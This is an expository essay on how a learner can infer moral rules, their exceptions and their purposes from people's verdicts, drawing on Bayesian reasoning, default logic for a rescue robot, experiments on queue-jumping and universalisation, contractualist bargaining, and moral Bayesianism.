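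The experiment supports the first half of this explanation better than the second. It shows that variety matters when the number of sightings stays the same, but it doesn't show that repeated sightings of one person add nothing, because Noah always saw a behaviour ten times. The stories also contain no verdicts on what people did, so participants had to infer what a city accepted from its inhabitants' public behaviour.

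The same reasoning applies to the newcomer's verdicts. Suppose she thinks that even if the group holds the strict rule, one villager in ten privately excuses life-saving breaches. If the group's rule has the clause, every villager accepts it. An approval now has a probability of 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.14 under the strict rule, so it favours the clause by only 6.8 to 1. However many rescues the same villager approves of, the ratio never rises above 10 to 1, because under the strict rule there is still a one in ten chance that he privately excuses such breaches. That is too little to overcome a starting disadvantage of 50 to 1. Approvals from three different villagers together favour the clause by about 312 to 1, which brings the overall odds to about 6.2 to 1 in its favour.

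### Letting one rule override another

A learner can also keep the rule about promises unchanged and let another rule override it. The philosopher John Horty developed a logic in which reasons for acting are default rules, which hold unless a stronger consideration defeats them. "If you promised to come, come" is one default, and "if somebody is drowning, rescue them" is another. A priority order determines which of two defaults is stronger.

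Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, use this logic to design an artificial agent that has to act for moral reasons while it does a job. Their example is a simulated robot that delivers packages across a narrow bridge. People wander about and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless the robot pulls them out. If the robot walks into somebody on the bridge, it pushes that person in. It needs two defaults:

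- If a person is on the bridge, wait.
- If a person is drowning, rescue them.

The agent works out what it ought to do by choosing a set of defaults that it can consistently act on. A default is triggered if its condition is true. It is conflicted if the agent cannot follow it while acting on the chosen set, and defeated if a triggered default with higher priority requires something incompatible. A default is binding if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated. The chosen set must contain exactly the defaults that are binding given that set. Horty calls such a set a proper scenario.

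Suppose one person is drowning, another stands on the bridge in the robot's way, and rescuing has priority over waiting. The set that contains only "wait" fails the test because "rescue" is triggered, incompatible with "wait" and stronger, so it defeats "wait". The set that contains only "rescue" passes because nothing stronger opposes it.

| Situation | Defaults the agent acts on |
|---|---|
| Somebody on the bridge, nobody drowning | Wait |
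| Somebody drowning, nobody on the bridge | Rescue |
| Both, and the agent can do both | Wait and rescue |
| Both, the agent can't do both, and rescuing has priority | Rescue |
| Both, the agent can't do both, and neither has priority | Either one, chosen at random |

The default about waiting contains no exception for drowning people. It applies whenever the agent can follow both rules, and the higher-ranked rule overrides it only when the agent can't. This leaves much less to learn, because a single ranking of ten rules settles all 45 possible conflicts between pairs, whereas a learner who relied on exceptions would have to learn one for each pair.

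A ranking can't represent every exception, though. If a friend has released a man from his promise, the promise no longer counts, even though no stronger duty competes with it. In the version of the logic that Baum and colleagues use, only an incompatible default can override a triggered one, so this exception has to go into the condition of the default about promises. A fixed ranking also doesn't reflect how much is at stake, unlike numerical weights, which let a large benefit outweigh a small one. The robot would hurry across an occupied bridge even if the person in the water could stay afloat for an hour. In another version of Horty's logic, further reasons can change the ranking from case to case, but the robot uses a fixed ranking.

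Baum and colleagues prefer defaults to the usual method of rewarding an agent for good behaviour. Rewards would require them to put a number on the moral quality of each act, and would leave the agent without an explicit reason for what it did.

### Learning priorities from corrections

The agent starts with no defaults and learns them from a moral judge, which can be a person or a program. When the agent does something wrong, the judge tells it what it should have done and gives the reason. The agent adds a default that links the reason to the required act, unless it already has it. It then ranks this default above every default it had been acting on.

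In the bridge example, the robot first ignores somebody in the water. The judge says it should have rescued them because a person was drowning, and the robot adds that default. Later it knocks somebody off the bridge, and the judge's correction gives it the default about waiting. Then it meets both situations at once. It has no ranking yet, so it chooses at random. Suppose it waits. The judge again says it should have rescued the drowning person. The robot already has this default, so it only ranks rescuing above waiting, and from then on it rescues the person whenever the two conflict.

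These corrections contain more information than the verdicts the newcomer hears. When a bystander excuses a man for missing a meeting, the newcomer has to work out which feature of the case excused him. The judge names the feature, so the robot never has to choose between a clause about lives and a clause about children. Baum and colleagues argue that people find it natural to give such reasons. That may be true when they train a machine, but parents correcting a child often leave the reason out.

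Baum and colleagues presented only a design. Dargasz built and tested a version in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025). She trained separate neural networks to deliver packages, to carry out rescues and to avoid pushing people, and wrote a program to act as the judge. After 100 rounds of feedback, the agent had learned both defaults and the priority of rescuing. In 1,000 test runs, it always delivered its package. At least one person ended up in the water in 631 runs, and the agent carried out the rescue every time. It also pushed people off the bridge 44 times, the same as the number of runs in which it detected a conflict between its duties. Dargasz concludes that it pushed people only when that was part of the fastest way to a rescue, which the judge's ranking allowed.

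The test shows that the method works in a small world with two duties and a judge who is never wrong or inconsistent. It also revealed a problem that more defaults would not solve. The judge counted stepping onto an occupied bridge as a violation, but the agent's network had learned only not to push anybody, because only pushing incurred a penalty. The program therefore kept correcting an agent that already had the right reasons in the right order, and the agent ignored the corrections. Similarly, two people can accept the same rule about promises but disagree about whether arriving an hour late breaks one.

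The agent does not learn probabilistically. One correction is enough to create a default or settle a priority, and the agent has no noise rate to allow for mistaken corrections. Suppose a second judge watches the robot go to the rescue and says that it should have waited. The update then ranks waiting above rescuing, but rescuing already ranks above waiting, so the rankings no longer form an order. Baum and colleagues leave inconsistent feedback to future work. A Bayesian learner could instead keep a probability for each ranking. If it assumed that judges name the wrong priority 5 per cent of the time, one correction would move it from even odds to 19 to 1, and a contrary one would return it to even odds. Three corrections in favour of rescuing and one against would leave the odds at 361 to 1 in favour of rescuing.

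The robot can also learn more from a single correction than the judge meant. Suppose it was following two defaults, waiting and keeping quiet near a hospital, when the judge told it to carry out a rescue. It would rank rescuing above both, although only waiting conflicted with the rescue. If a later rescue required sounding a siren outside the hospital, the robot would sound it because of a correction that had nothing to do with noise. A probabilistic learner could treat the correction as strong evidence that rescuing outranks waiting and weak evidence that it outranks keeping quiet.

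The robot's designers also determine which facts can serve as reasons, because they label each situation in advance with the facts that may matter, such as "a person is drowning". If a judge said that the robot should have kept waiting because the man in the water was only pretending to drown, the robot would have no label for pretending and could not form the default.

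## Exceptions that no list of rules contains

A Bayesian learner has the same problem as the robot if moral rules have exceptions that nobody can list in advance. Her hypothesis space doesn't contain the true rule, so every rule she considers is wrong in some cases, and more verdicts only make her more confident in the least inaccurate one.

Suppose the villagers excuse anyone who breaks a promise in order to save a life, and anyone who was tricked into making the promise. The newcomer has never thought about tricks, so she considers only the strict rule and the rule with an exception for saving lives. She initially thinks the second is 1/50 as probable as the first, and she assumes a noise rate of 5 per cent. She then hears 100 verdicts, in which bystanders condemn 90 ordinary breaches and excuse five that saved a life and five where the promise was obtained by a trick.

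The life-saving breaches bring the odds in favour of the clause to about 50,000 to 1. The breaches by tricked men don't change the odds, because each approval of them has a probability of 0.05 under either rule. She also can't tell from them that a rule is missing, because she expected about five mistaken verdicts in a hundred and five look mistaken. She will therefore put the probability that the villagers condemn the next tricked man who breaks his promise at 0.95, but they will excuse him.

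### What a run of condemnations can show

She could try to do without candidate rules and simply estimate s, the rate at which villagers condemn broken promises. Suppose she treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, as she did with the share of act-based rules, and then hears bystanders condemn 20 breaches out of 20. By the same formula as before, the probability that they will condemn the next one is 21/22, or 0.95. For a longer run:

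P(they condemn all of the next m breaches) = ∫ s^20 × s^m ds ÷ ∫ s^20 ds = 21 ÷ (21 + m)

| Further breaches | Probability that bystanders condemn every one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 |

The probability keeps falling towards zero as the run gets longer, and zero is the probability she gives to the claim that villagers condemn every breach. Her uniform prior spreads probability over infinitely many rates and leaves none for a rate of exactly 1, so the claim starts at zero and no run of condemnations can raise it.

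To take an exceptionless rule seriously, she has to reserve some probability for it in advance. Assuming that judges never make mistakes, 20 condemnations raise the rule's probability to 0.70 if she reserves 0.1 and spreads the rest evenly, but only to 0.175 if she reserves 0.01. The same verdicts can therefore lead her to quite different conclusions, depending on how much probability she reserved.

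Even the 0.95 is reliable only if the next broken promise comes from the same mix of cases as the first twenty. If one broken promise in a hundred saves a life, there is an 82 per cent chance that a sample of twenty includes no such case. She would need to hear of 300 broken promises to have a 95 per cent chance that at least one of them saved a life.

The problem gets worse if good excuses come in many kinds. Suppose there are 200 kinds, each present in one breach in 2,000, so that a tenth of all breaches have a good excuse. After 500 breaches, a learner will have met about 44 of the kinds, and only about five of them more than once. If she writes exceptions into her rule as "unless" clauses, then at a noise rate of 5 per cent she needs about two approvals for each clause, so she will have learned about five of the 200. The next good excuse she meets has a 78 per cent chance of being a kind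 she hasn't met before.

### Whether the rule still counts when it gives way

Philosophers disagree about what happens to a rule when it has an exception, and so about what the newcomer should learn. W. D. Ross, in *The Right and the Good* (1930), held that keeping promises, showing gratitude and not harming people are among our prima facie duties. Each always counts for or against an act, though another duty can outweigh it. On this view, it is true without exception that having promised to do something counts in favour of doing it. The newcomer should look for a short list of considerations and learn whether each counts for or against an act. She should not expect fixed weights to settle the rest, since Ross thought that no general ranking resolves conflicts between duties and that people have to judge each case.

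In *Ethics without Principles* (2004), Jonathan Dancy defends holism, the view that a feature that counts against one act can count for another or make no difference to it. Väyrynen, in *A Theory of Hedged Moral Principles*, distinguishes two things people may mean when they call a lie permissible. They may think the lie is somewhat wrong but outweighed, which is often the natural thing to say about a white lie that boosts somebody's confidence. Or they may think there is nothing wrong with it at all. Some people say this about lying to a government death squad that is hunting one's daughter, or about lying in the board game Diplomacy, which is no fun unless the players lie constantly.

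A bystander who says "that was fine" about a lie in Diplomacy may think that lying in a game isn't wrong, or that it is wrong but was outweighed by how clever and entertaining the move was. Both views predict the same verdict, so the newcomer can't tell which one he holds. She would learn more by asking him to compare two equally clever and entertaining moves, only one of which involves a lie. Suppose that a judge who always gives a lie a penalty of 5 units would prefer the honest move with probability 0.924, and that a judge who sees nothing wrong with lying in a game would choose at random. If the bystander prefers the lie, that favours the second kind of judge by 6.6 to 1.

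Whether a feature counts for or against an act must follow some pattern in people's verdicts, though an extreme holist might deny it. Without a pattern, knowing that people condemned forty lies would not help predict their verdict on the next, and a model with one fixed weight for each kind of character could not have predicted three quarters of the decisions on the Moral Machine website. Dancy's claim is about what really counts for and against acts, and it allows that a feature usually counts the same way. The newcomer still has to learn which circumstances reverse a feature's effect, and she has no more hope of listing those than of listing exceptions.

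### Learning why a rule holds

Väyrynen's own proposal gives her something easier to learn. If a feature counts against an act, we can ask why it does, and he calls the answer the reason's normative basis. Where that basis is absent, the feature doesn't count against the act, and the case is a permissible exception. A hedged principle says that lying is wrong except in cases of this kind. It can be true, and can explain why particular lies are wrong, without listing the exceptions.

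He illustrates this with two toy theories. According to the first, lying is wrong when, and because, it undermines useful practices such as trusting people's word. According to the second, it is wrong when, and because, the person addressed has a right to the truth. Either theory can excuse the Diplomacy players, the first because their lies may not harm trust outside the game, and the second because they all agreed to play knowing what it involved.

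The theories disagree about other cases, so the newcomer can use verdicts on those cases to distinguish them. Suppose a man tells his dying aunt a lie that nobody will discover. The lie can't damage trust, but the aunt arguably has a right to the truth. The newcomer thinks the theories are equally probable, and she assumes as usual that a bystander condemns an act with probability 0.9 if his rule covers it and 0.2 if it doesn't. If a bystander condemns this lie, her probability for the theory about rights rises from 0.5 to 0.82.

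This changes what she expects in a case nobody has mentioned. A busybody demands to know a villager's income, and the villager lies to her in front of the whole market. The lie is bad for trust, but the busybody had no right to an answer. Hearing about the aunt lowers the newcomer's probability of a condemnation from 0.55 to 0.33. A single condemnation has made her expect an exception, which no condemnation could do when her candidates were lists of clauses.

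The proposal's weakness as a guide for a learner is that Väyrynen defines the basis as whatever property makes the feature count. The learner knows what to look for but has no candidates, so somebody still has to think of trust and of rights. Väyrynen does require that a principle mention only conditions that help to explain the verdict, which rules out some bad candidates. For example, men who take birth control pills don't get pregnant, but the pills don't explain why. Similarly, a rule against breaking promises on Tuesdays fails because the day doesn't help to explain why the breach is wrong, even if every breach so far happened on a Tuesday.

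There should at least be fewer bases than exceptions. The 200 excuses that made the newcomer's list fail might come from three or four bases, in which case she could learn most of them from a few well-chosen verdicts.

### Principles that survive their exceptions

Mark Lance and Margaret Little also hold that a moral principle can explain verdicts without covering every case, and they call such principles defeasible generalisations. On their view, lying is wrong in conditions that are in some way privileged, and people understand the exceptions by seeing how they depart from those conditions. The newcomer should then try to learn which conditions are privileged, and she can't do this by counting how many lies are wrong. In a village where people spend every evening playing Diplomacy, most lies might be innocent, but the game would still be the special case. Väyrynen agrees that "lying is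 wrong" could be true even if only a few lies happened to be wrong.

*Moral Principles as Generics* (2023) compares moral principles with sentences such as "tigers are striped", which linguists call generics. People accept "ducks lay eggs", although only mature females do, and "ticks carry Lyme disease", although only about 1 per cent do. They reject "books are paperbacks", although most books are. So a generic can be true despite counterexamples, and it doesn't specify how many cases fit it. "Stealing is wrong" behaves in much the same way, since it doesn't specify how many thefts are wrong.

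The paper therefore draws the pessimistic conclusion that knowing that stealing is wrong gives a person less support than one might think for the verdict that a particular theft was wrong. Likewise, the newcomer should learn little from hearing a villager state a rule. If he would say "lying is wrong" with probability 0.9 when he condemns nearly all lies, and 0.6 when he condemns half of them, his saying it favours the higher rate by only 1.5 to 1. But she has also heard verdicts on particular lies, and she can learn from these how often people condemn them, so the pessimistic conclusion applies only to someone who has heard nothing but the rule.

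Some rules may have no exceptions. *Moral Principles as Generics* allows for this, and notes that it is hard to describe a realistic case in which torturing babies would be right. Some generics, such as "bishops move diagonally", also have no obvious exceptions. A committed Kantian would even reject the exceptions that most people make to rules about lying and promising.

The newcomer can reserve some probability for a rule having no exceptions, and she can reserve more for some rules than for others. But people's confidence that torturing babies is always wrong can't come from counting verdicts, because most of them have never heard a verdict on an actual case. They are sure because they can't think of anything that would justify it. Other rules avoid exceptions through their wording. Hardly anyone makes exceptions to "murder is wrong", because people seldom call a killing murder if they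 think it was justified. So instead of learning exceptions to the rule, the newcomer has to work out which killings count as murder.

### Thinking of a rule for the first time

Whichever of these views is right, the newcomer will sometimes have to consider a rule or a basis that had never occurred to her, and Bayes' theorem doesn't cover that step. Vallinder (2018) argues in *Bayesian Variations* that a Bayesian account of moral thinking has to allow for awareness growth, in which a person becomes able to consider a proposition for the first time.

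One of his examples is Judith Jarvis Thomson's story of someone who wakes up to find that a famous violinist with a fatal kidney disease has been plugged into her kidneys. He will die if she unplugs him within nine months. A reader who has never heard the story has never considered whether she must stay connected, and so assigns no probability to it, not even 0.5.

Vallinder distinguishes two ways in which the set of possibilities a person considers can grow, using the weather as an example. Someone who has thought of days only as warm or cold, and clear or rainy, may realise that each could also be windy or calm, which refines the possibilities she had. Or she may realise that it could snow, which adds a new one. Similarly, the newcomer refines her possibilities when she divides promises into those made freely and those made because of a trick. She adds one when she thinks of a rule that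 falls under none of her candidates.

Several philosophers and economists have proposed constraints on how her old probabilities should change. According to reverse Bayesianism, the ratios between them should stay the same. If she gave the strict rule a probability of 0.8 and "no rule" 0.2, and she then gives a newly imagined rule 0.5, the first two should fall to 0.4 and 0.1.

Vallinder reports a counterexample to reverse Bayesianism by Orri Stefánsson and Katie Steele. Your partner says she has to work late, but that evening you see her go into your best friend's house, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning your surprise party, which had not occurred to you. It seems reasonable for your confidence in the affair to fall by a larger proportion than your confidence that your partner is overworked, but reverse Bayesianism forbids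 this. A weaker constraint, awareness rigidity, requires only that the old probabilities still hold if you assume that one of the old possibilities is true.

Neither constraint determines the new rule's prior probability, which matters a great deal when she has already heard verdicts that bear on the rule. Suppose she has dismissed three approvals as mistakes, then notices that in each case somebody had tricked the man into promising. If a clause about tricks should have had 1/50 of the strict rule's probability before she heard the approvals, the odds are now 137 to 1 in its favour, as they were for the clause about saving lives. If it should have had 1/100,000, the odds are 15 to 1 against it.

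She has a reason to choose a low figure, because she went looking for a feature that the three cases shared, and any three cases share something. If she checked 1,000 features, each present in a tenth of all breaches, she should expect one to appear in all three cases by chance. A new case would be a fairer test, because she would have settled on the clause before hearing the verdict.

Alternatively, she can include a catch-all candidate from the beginning, "some rule I haven't thought of". Vallinder notes the objection that this requires her to put a probability on a proposition she doesn't understand. She also has to decide how probable each verdict is if the catch-all is true. If she assigns 0.5 to every verdict, forty condemnations of ordinary breaches will cut the odds of the catch-all against the strict rule by a factor of about 140 billion, leaving it too improbable to be useful when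 she needs it. She would do better to assume that the unknown rule agrees with the strict one about ordinary breaches and is equally likely to approve or condemn strange ones. The forty condemnations then leave the odds unchanged, and one approval of a strange breach multiplies them by 10. She can learn from the catch-all that her list is incomplete, but not what is missing.

### Asking what a queue is for

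People often seem to recognise exceptions that they were never taught. If a customer's nose starts to bleed, nearly everyone will let him take a napkin from a café without paying, though nobody learned this from a list of exceptions to the rule against stealing. Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine (2022), in *Flexibility in Moral Cognition*, suggest that people know a rule's purpose as well as its wording. They follow the simple wording most of the time and turn to the purpose when a case is unusual. This is close to Väyrynen's idea of a basis, and it leads to a prediction that experimenters can test.

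Kwon and colleagues tested it with the rule against cutting in line. They made videos of a game in which eight characters queue for water. On some maps there was a single well, or only one place to reach the stream, so a queue was the only fair way to share the water. On others everybody could draw water at once, and the queue served no purpose. Depending on the video, one, several or all eight characters left the line and went straight for the water. In the first study, 60 people finished the task (Kwon and colleagues excluded two) and judged whether one of the characters had acted acceptably.

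| Who left the line | Judged acceptable when a queue was needed | Judged acceptable when it was not |
|---|---|---|
| One character | 28% | 89.1% |
| Three or four | 57.3% | 96.6% |
| All eight | 72% | 95.4% |

Every participant accepted leaving the line in at least some videos, so nobody was applying "don't cut in line" literally. The delay that leaving the line caused didn't explain the difference between the maps either. In a second study, the other characters had to commit to a strategy beforehand, so one queue-jumper could not set off a rush, and the total time was the same in every video. People still accepted leaving the line far less often when a queue was needed (19.7 per cent) than when it was not (72.1 per cent).

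The first column of the table suggests that purpose is only part of the explanation. A single well needs a queue no matter how many people have left the line, yet acceptance rose from 28 to 72 per cent as more characters left. Kwon and colleagues suggest that people may condemn breaking a norm less when fewer people follow it. A newcomer predicting verdicts would therefore need to know what the queue is for and whether anyone is still waiting in it.

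In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022), Awad, Levine and colleagues used more familiar situations. They recruited 407 people, kept the 301 who passed an attention check, and assigned each to scenarios in a deli, at a bathroom or at airport security. Across the 25 scenarios, people had different reasons for skipping the queue. One customer had dropped his spoon and needed a new one, while another wanted to buy a second soda.

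The share of participants who approved of skipping the queue varied by degrees across the scenarios, with no sharp line between the reasons that counted and those that didn't. Their answers don't fit a rule that people may skip the queue unless they want the main thing it is for, such as buying food at the deli. That rule allows the man with the spoon and forbids the one who wants a soda, but it also forbids a diabetic who urgently needs sugar and allows a man with a series of questions about next week's catering order.

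### What would happen if everyone felt free to do it

Awad and colleagues also asked participants to rate how each case of queue-jumping would affect various people, and how much better or worse off people would be if everyone in that situation did the same. The last rating correlated most strongly with whether participants found the act acceptable. Psychologists call this kind of reasoning universalisation. It easily explains the spoon case, since a deli would run well if everybody who dropped a spoon could ask for another.

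The question has to be about what people feel free to do. If everyone became a dentist, the results would be terrible, but nothing bad happens when everyone is free to become one, because few people want to. Anyone who universalises therefore has to predict what others would choose.

A correlation between two answers from the same person is weak evidence of how that person reached either one. Someone may decide that an act is wrong and then assume that it would go badly if everyone did it. In their third study, Kwon and colleagues asked separate groups of people the two questions, after showing them videos that stopped just after one character left the line. The groups' average answers still had a correlation of 0.84 across 13 maps.

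Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, in *When it is not out of line to get out of line*, simulated all eight characters heading for the water by the shortest route, replanning at every step and treating each other as obstacles. They ran the simulation five times on each of 39 maps and compared the total time with that of an orderly queue. A separate group of participants estimated the same thing by eye, and their estimates correlated with the simulation at 0.84.

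Another 49 people judged whether it was acceptable for a lone character to leave the line, though ten of them were later dropped for failing control questions. On one map, leaving the line raised total welfare and equality and did very little harm. Participants still condemned it, and in the simulation everybody ended up worse off if all eight characters left the line.

A statistical model that combined universalisation with four measures of the act's real effects had a correlation of 0.89 with the average verdicts. The correlation fell to 0.84 without universalisation, and slightly further, to 0.83, without a measure of how many places other characters lost in the order of finishing. On its own, universalisation predicted verdicts less well (0.65) than the change in total welfare did (0.73). In analyses of individual participants, universalisation made a significant difference for 64 per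 cent of them.

This is good evidence that people use universalisation alongside actual outcomes. How much each factor contributes is less certain, because the model had five overlapping measures and only 39 maps to fit. It implied that, other things being equal, people thought better of an act that increased inequality, which is hard to believe and may just reflect the overlap.

The newcomer's harder problem is deciding how to describe the act that everyone would be free to do. Cutting in line goes badly if everyone does it, while cutting in line to replace a dropped spoon does not. Cutting in line to buy a sandwich on one's fortieth birthday would also go well, because it hardly ever happens. Any act passes the test if it is described narrowly enough, so she has to know already that a dropped spoon is relevant and a birthday is not. The videos avoided this difficulty because every character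 wanted the same thing.

### What the people affected would agree to

One way to rule out the birthday as an excuse is to ask whether the others in the queue would accept it. *Resource-rational contractualism*, by Levine, Chater and colleagues, builds a theory of moral judgement on this idea. In this theory, people whose interests conflict would ideally negotiate an arrangement that left each of them better off. That usually takes too long, so they imagine what the others would say, or reuse a rule that has worked before. A rule is then a low-effort approximation to such an agreement, and an exception is a case where the approximation is poor enough to be worth correcting.

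The theory also explains why useful rules are bound to have exceptions. A rule against robbing a particular woman in a floral dress at a named café on 7 May would never be wrong, but it would cover only one situation. "Don't do anything!" would always apply and would usually be wrong. Any rule short enough to remember and general enough to use falls between these extremes, so it will be wrong in some cases.

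Levine and colleagues work out what people would agree to using John Nash's solution to the bargaining problem, which picks the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. Suppose two people share ten tokens, worth $1 each to one of them and $2 each to the other. Giving all ten to the second person would produce the largest total, $20, but the first would get nothing and refuse. The product is largest when each gets five tokens, although the total is then only $15.

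In one experiment, participants read about somebody who could earn a large sum by painting a neighbour's house blue while the neighbour could not be reached. No ordinary list of exceptions to the rule against interfering with other people's property includes this case. Participants tended to find painting the house acceptable if the neighbour received a large enough share of the money. Models based on rules or on total welfare predicted these judgements less well than a model of what the neighbour would have agreed to.

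Suppose, to use invented figures, that the job pays $20,000 and the neighbour values the cost of repainting and the annoyance at $3,000. Any payment to the neighbour between those two sums leaves both better off, and Nash's solution sets it at $11,500, a gain of $8,500 for each. Someone who had never heard a verdict on house-painting could work out that paying $100 would not excuse the painter and that paying $11,500 probably would.

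She would also have to guess whether a judge would reason a case through at all. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Resource-rational moral judgment*, varied the stakes in two moral dilemmas and found that higher stakes led people to rely more on reasoning the case through and less on a general rule. (The evidence that language models did the same was mixed.) A villager might therefore apply the rule and condemn a small breach, but think harder about a larger one and excuse it, even if it was no better justified. The newcomer could easily conclude, wrongly, that the rule has an exception for large breaches.

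Imagined agreement also gives some wrong predictions. Levine and colleagues point out that a desperate worker may accept terrible pay and conditions because he has no better option. Both sides gain and both agree, yet many people think the employer does wrong. People also condemn some acts that seem to have no victim whose consent the newcomer could imagine, such as consensual incest or eating certain foods. If her village has such rules, she must learn both the rules and their exceptions from the villagers' verdicts.

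## Whether other people's verdicts are evidence of what is right

The newcomer can now predict much of what the villagers will say about broken promises, but she can't tell from this alone whether breaking a promise is wrong. To infer that from their verdicts, she must also assume that the villagers are more likely to condemn an act if it is wrong than if it is not.

Let W be "breaking a promise is wrong" and R, as before, "the group holds the rule". Suppose she thinks a group would hold the rule with probability 0.7 if breaking promises were wrong and 0.3 if it were not. If she starts at 0.5 for W, she also starts at 0.5 for R. A disinterested bystander's condemnation then raises R to 0.82. Assuming that his verdict bears on W only by showing what the group's rule is:

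P(W | C) = P(W | R) × P(R | C) + P(W | not R) × P(not R | C) = 0.7 × 0.82 + 0.3 × 0.18 ≈ 0.63

Further condemnations soon make her nearly certain of the group's rule, but they cannot raise the probability that breaking a promise is wrong above 0.70. The last column of the table shows the result if she forgets that the villagers share a rule and treats each as an independent judge of right and wrong.

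| Condemnations | Probability that the group holds the rule | Probability that breaking a promise is wrong | The same, if she treats the villagers as independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| 10 | Nearly 1 | 0.70 | 0.99 |

This differs from villagers copying each other's remarks, because here each of them may sincerely apply a rule that they all learned in childhood.

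Suppose the villagers condemn marrying outsiders because they dislike strangers, and would condemn it whether or not it was wrong. Their verdicts then give a learner no reason to think it wrong. But if she doesn't know about the prejudice and treats the villagers as independent judges, ten condemnations will make her 99 per cent sure that they are right. More condemnations will only make her surer, and the villagers' agreement can't reveal the prejudice, since they would also agree if they had discovered a moral truth.

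She can't get the figures of 0.7 and 0.3 by counting verdicts either. She could check how reliable a weather forecaster is by comparing his forecasts with the weather, but to check the villagers' verdicts she would need some other way of telling which acts are wrong.

### Degrees of confidence in moral judgements

The newcomer assumes moral Bayesianism by putting a probability on W. This is the view that degrees of confidence in moral judgements should obey the rules of probability. How confident someone is that an act is wrong differs from how wrong they think it is. Someone can be equally sure that lying to a friend for gain is wrong and that killing an innocent person is wrong, and still think the killing is far worse.

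Nissan-Rozen (2017), in *Reasoning with comparative moral judgements*, introduces the view with the trolley problem. After much reading and discussion, he still tends to accept that one may pull the switch, that one may not push the man, and that there is no morally significant difference between the two cases. These three claims can't all be true. But he can consistently give each a probability of 2/3, by giving 1/3 to each of the three ways in which exactly one of them is false. Similarly, a person can expect each ticket in a lottery to lose while being certain that one will win.

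His main argument concerns how people revise comparisons. Suppose the newcomer thinks it better to help her brother (a) than a neighbour (b), and better to help a neighbour than a stranger (c), so her ranking is a > b > c. An argument then convinces her that c > a. Call her new ranking X. Nissan-Rozen sets three conditions on how she should revise:

- Stability: an input that agrees with her ranking leaves it unchanged.
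- Respectfulness: her new ranking agrees with the input.
- Commutativity: the order of two consistent inputs makes no difference.

Suppose she also hears an argument for a > b. If she hears it first, it changes nothing, and the argument for c > a then takes her to X. If she hears it second, she must still end at X, and X must include a > b. Since X also includes c > a, it must be c > a > b. But she could have heard an argument for b > c instead, and by the same reasoning X would have to be b > c > a. X can't be both rankings, so no method of revising rankings meets all three conditions.

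The proof assumes that her state of mind consists only of a ranking. Someone who rejected probabilities could deny stability. She could say that an argument for a > b makes her hold that comparison more firmly, so when a conflict arises she keeps it and gives up b > c. Nissan-Rozen would call this an unorthodox form of Bayesianism, because it admits degrees. The proof therefore supports degrees of some kind, but he relies on existing arguments about ordinary beliefs for the claim that they should be probabilities.

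A Bayesian still has to explain how an argument can change her mind without making her certain. Nissan-Rozen uses a rule devised by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. If an experience changes the probability of A from p(A) to q(A), the new probability of any other claim B is:

q(B) = q(A) × p(B | A) + q(not A) × p(B | not A)

The order of the evidence makes no difference if each piece is identified by how much it multiplies the odds. Raising a probability from 0.2 to 0.4 multiplies the odds by 2.67, and raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 multiplies them by 2.25. In the reverse order, the same two pieces of evidence raise the probability from 0.2 to 0.36 and then to 0.6. Order can appear to matter because raising a probability from 0.2 to 0.4 and then to 0.6 differs from raising it to 0.6 and then lowering it to 0.4, but those changes come from different pieces of evidence.

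### Testing whether the degrees add up

*Empirical Evidence for Moral Bayesianism*, by Cohen, Nissan-Rozen and Maril, tests the separate question of whether people's moral confidence behaves like probability. If either tea or coffee will be served, but not both, someone who is 70 per cent confident of tea should be 30 per cent confident of coffee. Her desires don't have to add up to 100 per cent, since she could want each very much.

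The researchers gave participants dilemmas with two incompatible outcomes, such as a country admitting refugees or sending them back. Each participant rated only one of the two on a sliding scale, scored from 0 to 100. The researchers then added the average ratings for the two outcomes and measured how far the total was from 100.

In the first study, 389 people rated beliefs and desires about 76 dilemmas, and the totals for beliefs were significantly closer to 100. In the second, 355 people rated beliefs, desires or moral judgements.

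| What participants rated | Average distance of the total from 100 |
|---|---|
| How far they believed it would happen | 7.04 |
| How appropriate they deemed it | 10.75 |
| How much they wanted it | 16.62 |

Moral judgements differed significantly from desires but not from beliefs. A Bayesian analysis found no evidence either way on whether moral judgements matched beliefs, so the results are better evidence that moral judgements differ from desires than that they resemble beliefs.

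The third study, with 717 people and 21 moral dilemmas, tested whether people's desires about moral matters aggregate better than their desires about holidays or drinks, as they should if people want what they think is right. They did, and average desires also correlated with average moral judgements.

The averages can hide what individuals think, though. If half the participants would rate both outcomes at 90 and the other half would rate both at 10, each average would be 50 and the total 100, although nobody's two ratings added up to 100. Another problem is that the question "To what extent do you deem it appropriate" may measure how good an option seems instead of how sure someone is that it is right. If two options are both permissible, a participant could reasonably rate both at 100. Cohen and colleagues reply that the Hebrew word they used has a more distinctly moral sense than "appropriate",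 but this doesn't separate confidence from degree of rightness.

### What a non-cognitivist can accept

Non-cognitivists hold that moral judgements express attitudes, such as disapproval, rather than beliefs. They can accept everything the newcomer has inferred about the villagers' rules, because those rules are ordinary facts about people. They have more trouble with the probability that breaking a promise is wrong, since on their view there may be no belief for that probability to measure.

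Cohen and colleagues describe two kinds of reply. In one, some non-cognitivists treat moral confidence as belief in a non-moral claim, such as that an act is of a kind one disapproves of. On this account, the newcomer can still learn from verdicts. If she disapproves of betraying people's trust and hears a villager condemn a man, she can raise her probability that he betrayed somebody, but she cannot use the verdict to find out whether betrayal deserves disapproval.

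Others treat confidence as a feature of the attitude itself, such as how little ambivalence a person feels. They need to explain why ambivalence should obey the laws of probability. Nissan-Rozen argues that if they succeed, their disagreement with the Bayesian is only about terminology. The third study is a problem for both replies, because a non-cognitivist also has to explain why people's desires follow their moral confidence.

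### Whether to take somebody's word for it

Even if verdicts make it probable that an act is wrong, many philosophers are uneasy about adopting a moral view on somebody's word. *A plea for moral deference* notes that they have called it "unacceptable", "off-putting" and "fishy". In an example from the philosopher Alison Hills, Eleanor enjoys eating meat but has realised that it raises moral issues. She asks a trustworthy friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes this without further thought.

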